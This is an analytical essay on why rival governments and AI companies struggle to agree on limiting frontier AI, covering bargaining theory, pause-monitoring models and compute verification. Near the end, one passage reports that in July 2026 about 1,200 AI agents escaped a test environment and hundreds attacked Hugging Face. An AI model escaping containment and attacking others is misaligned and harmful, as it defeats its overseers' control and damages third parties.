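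Two governments could open all their files to each other and still disagree about how big the danger from AI is, since researchers who have read the same papers give very different estimates. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, deals mainly with future AI systems that bargain with one another. He points out that parties can begin with different but reasonable prior beliefs, and that no rule of rationality determines which is right. One party may then consider its threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Fearon recognises that equally informed people can disagree because the world is complicated, but he treats this as a limit of human reasoning and leaves it out of his theory. For AI, such disagreement may be the more important cause of failure to reach terms, because sharing information might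 not resolve it.

It is also hard to predict which negotiations will fail. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is therefore like explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, an observer of AI talks could be right that secrecy makes failure more likely and still be unable to predict whether the next round will succeed.

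### Prizes that are hard to split

Fearon finds indivisible stakes less convincing than his other two explanations. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. But even when a stake can't be divided, rivals can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. When nobody will consider such solutions, Fearon thinks the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the stakes themselves.

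Indivisibility, the difficulty of dividing what is at stake, probably explains less of the AI race than it first seems to. Many advocates of racing believe that the first to build superintelligence will gain what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take control of everyone else. Only one party can be first, but it can share much of what it wins. Torges considers having developers build a single joint system and negotiate over the equity. Governments could also promise each other access to models, profits or medical discoveries. These promises would mean little if the winner became too strong for anyone to enforce them, but that is a commitment problem rather than an indivisibility problem.

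### Who gives up what

Rivals who know that a deal would help them both may still want different terms. Suppose A has 100 units of compute and B has 40. If they freeze their compute, A keeps its lead of 60. If both cut their compute by half, the lead shrinks to 30, but A still has two and a half times as much as B. A common ceiling of 60 lets B catch up and forces A to shut down 40 units. People could defend the freeze because it lets each side keep what it has built, the halving because it requires equal sacrifice, and the ceiling because it gives both equal rights. A will probably think the freeze and the halving are fair, while B will probably think the ceiling is.

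The United States and China would face this dispute over almost any limit on compute. The United States restricts exports to limit China's supply of advanced chips. A freeze would hold China to the effects of those restrictions for as long as the treaty lasted, while a common ceiling would require the United States to give up an advantage it is trying to protect. A cap on capability also favours the follower, which can keep building until it catches up with the leader at the cap.

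Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem. The parties can choose from several efficient deals, meaning deals that can't be changed to help one side without hurting the other, but they rank those deals differently. In the standard example, two people would rather go to a concert together than separately, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their favourite, they end up going separately.

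Appeals to fairness may not help, because one deal may produce the largest total benefit while another divides the benefit more equally. A party may also reject an offer that would leave it better off, to discourage others from exploiting it. Torges cites experiments in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. People raised with different customs can evidently have quite different ideas of a reasonable offer.

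Agreement also depends on how close the race is. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits to a standard first, the other does best to adopt it, just as a concert-goer will follow a companion who has already bought a ticket. In a close race, both may commit before they see what the other has chosen, and their standards may be incompatible.

Torges argues that rivals can agree more easily while they don't know who would gain. Today's developers can't tell how a given arrangement would affect them in the long run, but they can be fairly sure that a conflict would be terrible, so they have less reason to fight over details. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that teams take fewer risks when none knows its position in the race. This is a good reason to negotiate early. The argument applies less to compute, because the United States and China presumably have a fair idea of who has more.

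### Holding out for a better deal

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that every attempt at international cooperation has two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement and concluded that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for decades, because they have more to lose by cheating. Fearon accepts this but points out that a longer future also makes better terms more valuable, so states hold out longer to get them.

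His model has two possible deals, one better for each state. Until one of them gives in, both pay for the stand-off. Let x and y be the first state's yearly benefit under its better and its worse deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses every year without a deal, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future. If they don't settle immediately, they wait on average

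(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

years. Suppose that x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the wait averages one year. At 5 per cent, when they care more about the future, it averages two years, and at 2 per cent it averages five. If the yearly losses double to 10, each of these waits falls by half.

Fearon sees this kind of stand-off in the early Cold War. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that America's bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". One historian of the period concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get, which would make the situation a deadlock. Fearon thinks they knew the race was costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. The distinction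 matters for AI too, because more negotiation can't end a deadlock unless the parties' preferences change, while anything that makes waiting worse for them could end a stand-off.

Better verification doesn't stop rivals from disagreeing over terms. By the early 1960s, satellites let each superpower monitor the other's missiles. Yet in the SALT I talks, which produced a treaty in 1972, the main obstacles were how many missile defences each side could have and where, which missiles to count, and how the totals should compare. Terms have also been hard to settle in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

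Fearon acknowledges that these delays also arose because the issues were complicated and leaders needed time to build support at home. His result also depends on the parties choosing between only two deals. When they can propose any compromise, bargaining theory doesn't clearly predict whether a longer future will delay agreement.

If he is right, rivals in AI should find temporary agreements easier to reach than permanent ones. They have less reason to hold out over the terms of a one-year freeze, provided they don't expect their positions at the end of that year to decide who dominates afterwards. Rivals who believe AGI is close should also be less stubborn, because they expect less time to enjoy better terms. But in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, the same belief makes cheating more attractive, because AGI may arrive before anyone can retaliate.

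Winning better terms can also make a deal harder to enforce. Fearon shows that when two states are equally powerful, an even deal is the easiest to enforce, because a side with poor terms has more to gain by cheating. If states expect that they couldn't enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously, although they may sign vague statements for political purposes. The weak AI agreements between the United States and China could reflect this, or a stand-off in which each government is waiting for better terms.

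### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A danger that threatens everyone may do little to make rivals compromise on their shares if they don't know what would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a laboratory game about climate change. When players knew the threshold at which catastrophe would strike, their groups were almost certain to cooperate and avoid it. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference. But when players didn't know exactly where the threshold lay, the game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

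Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe the design. Each of ten players received €31, of which €11 was for buying tokens that stood for cuts in emissions. A player could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every token paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer tokens than the threshold, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many tokens to buy.

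| Where the threshold lay | Approximate value of one more token to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it completes the total | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The middle column follows from the payoffs and explains the pattern. Ten players can buy only 100 cheap tokens together, so to reach 150 they also need tokens at €1. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back. Nobody who cares only about money will pay €1 for this, although the token is worth about €2 to the group. Buying it becomes profitable for the buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about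 16 tokens. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a dividing line of this kind. Even when the range was narrower than that, most groups failed, though each version had only ten groups, so the 40 per cent that succeeded were just four groups.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a game would help groups cooperate. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40 to contribute over ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. For the others, the computer would draw it at random between $0 and $240. In round six, some of these groups learned that the threshold lay within 30 per cent of $120, and others that it lay within 10 per cent. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss.

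This is discouraging for AI. The players knew the odds, but nobody knows at what level of AI capability people would lose control, or whether there is a single such level. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero before countries' incentives changed, and that science could never reduce it that far. If AI is similar, better evidence about which systems are dangerous would help cooperation more than further warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be.

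A treaty could set its own limit, such as an amount of compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. Climate negotiators did this when they chose 2°C, which Hurlstone and colleagues say is not a scientifically established threshold. An agreed limit defines what counts as a violation, but each party may still believe that the real danger lies beyond it and that exceeding it slightly is safe. Even so, earlier experiments found more cooperation with an uncertain danger threshold than with none.

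AI rivals are also less equal than most players in these games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which software made three players in each group of six contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing. This left the second three richer, and they went on contributing much less once they could choose. In another version, where players could announce pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups avoided catastrophe far more often. A leading country might likewise win over a follower by offering to give up more, if the follower believed the offer.

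Laboratory groups are a rough stand-in for states. Hurlstone and colleagues recruited players on a university campus who risked a few dozen dollars and answered to nobody. Cooperation should be easier for governments because they have expert advisers and years in which to reward or punish one another, but harder because they have to defend the terms at home. *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations* (2018) points out that most of these experiments ask people to pay into a common fund, whereas states have to negotiate over who pays what. The temptation to take the risk is probably much stronger in AI, because a developer that pushes past the danger point might win the race, while a player who holds back money in such a game saves a few euros.

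## Why promises of restraint are hard to keep and to check

Rivals who have agreed on terms still need to believe that both will keep the deal. Believing this is hardest when one is about to become much stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can make a bargain fail even when both sides prefer it to war and neither is hiding information.

Suppose two states share a prize that yields 1 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but B is growing, and from next year A's chance will be only 30 per cent. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 a year, and B can expect 0.32. Both would do better with a permanent equal split. But from next year B could expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year, from a war, so it would no longer settle for half.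 That would leave A with at most 0.44. B could offer A the whole prize in the first year, but if A cares enough about later years, this won't make up the difference, and A will attack while it still has the advantage.

If A's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, B would demand 0.48 of the prize and leave A 0.52, so A would have no reason to fight. For patient states, the deal breaks down when the fall in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. In this example, the fall would have to be more than 25 percentage points.

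A country that expects its rival to overtake it in AI is in A's position and can't trust a promise to share the benefits later. A country that expects to gain a decisive lead is in B's position, and may make that promise sincerely but have no way to guarantee it will keep it. The shift would be far larger than 25 points if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, but it might be small enough for a deal to survive if followers could quickly copy the winner's work.

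Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage, because a side that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. It can also operate when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. A series of concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it suddenly can. Compute is also a source of power. A leader in AI might let a follower buy somewhat more of it, but not enough to automate the follower's own AI research.

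Better information doesn't solve this problem and sometimes makes it worse. In the 1930s, Britain kept making concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what would satisfy him. As it learned more, it became surer that he wanted things it would never give up, and more willing to fight. AI rivals that shared more information with each other might also find that their aims are incompatible.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory explains the start of wars better than their end, since it isn't clear how fighting would make the broken promise credible. An AI race has a more obvious end, when somebody wins, but an agreement is meant to prevent that outcome.

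### A pause that gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long two countries could sustain a pause in frontier development when each might cheat. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. During the pause, both stop capability research but continue safety research. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

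| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | A country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that advances secretly gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The rival's threat to restart is credible because it gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

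Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and let w be the response window, the number of months the rival has to detect the breakout and answer it. The cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 detections a month. This gives a cheat only a 32 per cent chance of being caught, which is enough to cancel the expected gain.

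A government may want more protection than that, since a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, each unit of monitoring (m) costs each country 27, so that much would cost each about 5.2. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 against 1.0), so neither would pay for it. The most they would pay for is 0.0556 detections a month (1.5/27).

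Deterrence therefore needs at least 0.383/w, and the countries will accept at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would leave them worse off than not cooperating.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles each country's capacity for research every year. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. A follower that waits until month 24 to cheat has far more compute, so it needs less than half as long to reach that level.

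| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Detections a month needed to deter | Cooperation payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. The capability gap between them may be the same as when they signed, so a government that tracks only that gap will get no warning.

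The date is sensitive to the price of monitoring. At half the price, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. It may continue after that, because the pause in the example lasts 36 months and a country that cheated so late couldn't catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies. At double the price, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, so the agreement never starts.

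Cooperation lasts only to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, or if compute doubles every three months. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove this time limit in the model, but the countries would then have to agree on the size of those stocks. Gan suggests that both could instead commit to the same amount of safety research. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and in the example it then lasts to month 25.5.

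### Why near equals have less time

In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, which spread to it over time. As it closes in on a paused leader, it has less left to learn and slows down, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower with as much compute as the leader can do its own research at full speed and closes the same gap in 4.4 months. The countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter this follower, which they would pay for at half the baseline price but not at the full price.

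If the two rivals start out equal, a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation never starts. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, close to the gap in Gan's example. But such a gap could leave a long or short response window, depending on how far the follower relies on the leader's discoveries. Gan didn't measure this. The 81 per cent follows from assuming a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.

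Cooperation also ends sooner if a race would favour the leader. If the leader would get 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement as it stands, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it lasts until month 2.9.

These dates are not reliable forecasts. Gan's single-author working paper uses illustrative payoffs and an illustrative monitoring price, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would require a window of 8.9 months, and cooperation would last only about 11 months. Racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible, so two countries that could keep a pause might still fail to begin one.

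The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for launching a cyberattack or coercing the other country.

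The danger of a race can bring rivals to an agreement, but it can also weaken the threat that deters them from cheating. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in the example. A country that discovers cheating would rather let the cheat win than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but rising monitoring costs end cooperation at month 10.4.

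### What inspectors would learn

Gan measures the burden of monitoring in resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) instead treat the inspectors' budget as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and see the main problem as what inspectors learn. Inspectors who see too little can't rule out cheating, but those who see enough to do so may also learn where to strike, whom to recruit or how weak the other side is. When no level of access is both reassuring and safe, rivals can't make a deal, however much it would save them.

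After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide by then but believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of the obstruction, inspectors could not establish that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without on-site access.

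In Gan's example, the agreement can't start if monitoring costs more than 47 a unit, and monitoring already costs 27 in resources. If each unit also exposed secrets worth 20 to the country under inspection, the total cost would reach that limit at the start. The other country can also benefit from the exposed secrets. If inspectors from the following country brought home the leader's training methods, the follower could catch up sooner, shortening the response window that inspection was meant to protect.

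Secrecy is a particular problem for AI because a valuable model is a file that someone can copy. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that governments want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a navy by counting its warships, but they couldn't learn from a count of chips whether those chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, they would have to examine work that companies have good reason to keep secret.

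### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides inspectors' work into confirming that developers use their declared chips as they claim and making sure that nobody is running a large undeclared project. It focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

Counting chips is the easiest way to start checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin immediately by letting foreign inspectors into data centres to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because the supply chain has few companies and a developer could spread one training run over many sites. The count fails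 if a country smuggles chips or stockpiles them before counting begins. Governments could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer servers around the world, but chips would need better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would expose a government that was disguising its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's text replies but not the much larger volume of data exchanged in a large training run. Developers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors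 wouldn't need to see any code. Better algorithms could still defeat the limit by letting small clusters train dangerous models.

Training records would let a developer account for its compute. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that the records account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, probably too few for a large violation. But across fifty such sites, the unexplained hours would equal the monthly capacity of two and a half data centres, so the 5 per cent gap matters if a developer can combine those hours.

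Inspectors would test the records by repeating parts of the declared work on computers that both countries trust not to leak it. No such shared facility was ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they say one would be hard to set up. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run.

Some current chips can test an AI model for dangerous abilities while keeping the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer, but they may not be secure enough to stop a determined government. Even a genuine result may be weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous, since Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature.

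Hardware could do some of the checking. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small processor that sits with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, records what the chip does and can block forbidden work. This device could ease the conflict between transparency and security by confirming that a developer had followed a rule without revealing the code. It could also help with the commitment problem, because a country would find it harder to break a promise that its own chips enforced.

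This technology isn't ready for use between rivals. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around both built-in features and attached monitoring devices until much more research is done. Governments would also worry that whoever designed the device had hidden a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs each make a processor to the same specification, and that the system lock if the processors' outputs differ. A device that can switch off a chip is also dangerous because one bloc might use a hidden flaw to disable another's computers.

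Factory checks would catch large-scale tampering more reliably than small-scale tampering. If inspectors closely examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100. A cheat might need thousands of compromised devices to train a large model in secret, but only one to steal a model.

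People are probably the most available source of evidence. Inspectors can interview engineers, and a treaty can protect and reward whistleblowers, without any new technology. Intelligence agencies can also look for violations without the other country's consent. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government might keep a small team quiet through loyalty or fear, but a project that needed thousands of workers would be harder to hide.

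Imperfect methods could be useful in combination. Two independent checks that each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a breakout in time would together have a 36 per cent chance, slightly more than the 32 per cent that is enough to deter one in Gan's example. Interviews and chip counts might deter cheating long before inspectors could be sure of catching it. But Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas inspectors would have to find evidence quickly and convince a government to act on it.

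### Reassuring a rival, or threatening it

Even without a treaty, the stronger country might try to convince the weaker one that it has little to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the ability. The aim is to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first, as state A did in the example above. The United States could, for instance, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could also make public promises, so that its leaders would suffer political damage at home if they broke them, which is known as an audience cost.

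The main objection to such signals is that a government may give up too little by sending them, compared with the power it could gain. An aggressive government would accept limits for a few years if it expected to dominate the world afterwards. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A rival may believe today's leaders but still fear their successors, or fear what today's leaders would become once they had overwhelming power.

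They reply that a rival need not be completely reassured, because it has several reasons to doubt the threat. Suppose a government would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use the power. Multiplying these gives 15 per cent, so the government would attack. If signs of restraint reduce the last figure to 30 per cent, the total falls to 7.5 per cent and it doesn't attack. But if it were certain of the first two points, the same signs would only reduce the total to 30 per cent, and it would still attack. Restraint is therefore more useful while a decisive lead still looks doubtful than when one is close.

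In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical attacks on data centres. Under this approach, a state doesn't have to trust its rival's promises, but it still has to know what the rival is building.

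In Gan's example, effective sabotage would make an agreement last longer. If sabotage left a country caught cheating with 0 instead of the 1.0 it gets from a race, a 22 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. The countries would then need a window of only 4.4 months, and cooperation could last until about month 30.

But the sabotage could start the war everyone wants to avoid. Large commercial training runs and bids for dominance use much the same chips and buildings, and nobody has agreed where one becomes the other, so a government might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had finished. It may also be reluctant to attack a nuclear power's data centres, and a rival that doubts the threat won't be deterred. According to Patell and Guest, researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are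 among those who consider it most likely.

### Who decides when the limits end

Countries that accept a limit will want to know how they can get out of it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens if one party wants to leave. An AI treaty written the same way would leave open when it is safe to resume development.

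If lifting a limit requires every party's consent, any one of them can keep it in place indefinitely, including a front-runner that wants to preserve its lead. If each party can leave whenever it likes, the limit lasts only as long as the least worried party wants it to. A fixed expiry date avoids arguments about whether the world has become safe enough, but companies can spend the last months preparing to race once the limit expires.

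The parties could ask a council of experts to decide when to lift the limit. Even if its members agreed on the evidence, they might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. Companies with money at stake would press for a favourable decision, and opponents of AI might try to keep the limit even after the danger had passed. Governments may also hesitate to sign if they can't overrule scientists on a decision that affects their industries. The council could instead judge narrower technical questions, such as whether a method can prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement, but governments would still have to agree beforehand on which answers would be enough to lift the limit.

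Finke recommends a limit on training compute for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions under which development could safely continue, and the parties would then raise the limit in steps. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up.

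That notice period might be too short for the other parties. In Gan's example, each country needs a response window of at least 6.89 months, and a government could prepare in secret before announcing its exit. Longer notice would protect the countries that stay, but a country with good reason to leave might break the agreement rather than wait. Gan's results suggest using shorter pauses or inspection standards that tighten over time. The parties would have to write the tighter standards into the treaty at the start, because a country that expects to gain from a breakout has a strong incentive to refuse them later.

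## Agreements among researchers and among companies

Researchers could try to slow AI without a treaty by agreeing not to do certain work or not to publish it, but almost all of them would have to comply. Suppose 50 research groups could each make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 keep it secret is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If each group had a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all 50 keep it secret would still be only about 60 per cent.

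### Why researchers struggle to hold back

A scientist who withholds a result gives up the credit for being first, and if someone else publishes it a year later, withholding it has only delayed its release. A researcher who refuses to work on a project may achieve even less, because the company can hire a replacement. Researchers who dislike one laboratory's restrictions can move to another. Journals and conferences have little control over what is released, since authors can put a paper or a model online the day they finish it.

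In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published a copy of similar size. OpenAI released the full version in November, nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Less demanding professional norms have had more success. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, though a year later it moved the question to a checklist. Employees have also sometimes changed their company's policy. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. None of this slowed the growth of AI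 capabilities, and AI researchers have never agreed on anything like the moratorium that biologists observed on some genetic experiments in the 1970s.

Some researchers resign over safety concerns. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, partly because people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a few years. A resignation can alarm the public, but it also removes an employee who might have objected to the company's next risky decision.

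### Five conditions for cooperation

A few companies decide what most of these researchers build, so an agreement among companies could achieve more than a norm among scientists. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too:

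- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The stag hunt from the first section shows how these factors combine. Two companies get 5 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it does better by holding back if p is above one third.

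Any one of four changes would lower the trust required to a one-in-five chance that the rival shows restraint. The payoff for mutual restraint could rise from 5 to 7, the payoff for racing alone could fall from 3 to 1, the payoff for being left behind could rise from 0 to 0.5, or the payoff for a mutual race could fall from 1 to 0.5. The last two changes are only a quarter as large as the first two, but they have the same effect because a company that expects its rival to race four times in five cares mostly about the outcomes in which the rival races. Where trust is low, companies may encourage restraint more effectively by limiting what a cautious competitor can lose than by offering it a bigger reward.

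Frontier developers trusted each other enough in 2026 to do some work together. In September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But none of the companies could see what the others were training internally.

The shared benefit of cooperation is clearest when it protects revenue. In April 2026 the same three companies were reportedly working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The main benefit of slower development would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which is harder to include in a budget and which each company would share with the rest of the world.

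In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone gives up most of its chance at the prize, and a real company would also risk losing investors and staff. Its directors also have legal duties to shareholders, which *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists among the risks of joining an agreed slowdown.

How much a company would gain by defecting is less clear. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers, partly because they know more about the market when they enter it. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case a company that falls behind one year could catch up the next. But Amodei argues that developers have begun using AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between generations of models. If he is right, a small lead could grow quickly, and defecting would become more attractive.

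The companies share some of the damage from accidents. In July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight describe this as a wake-up call for the industry. But the company responsible for an accident may suffer most of the commercial damage, while its rivals gain its customers. Askell and colleagues add that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Companies therefore have less reason to prevent accidents than the public would like.

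### What US antitrust law allows

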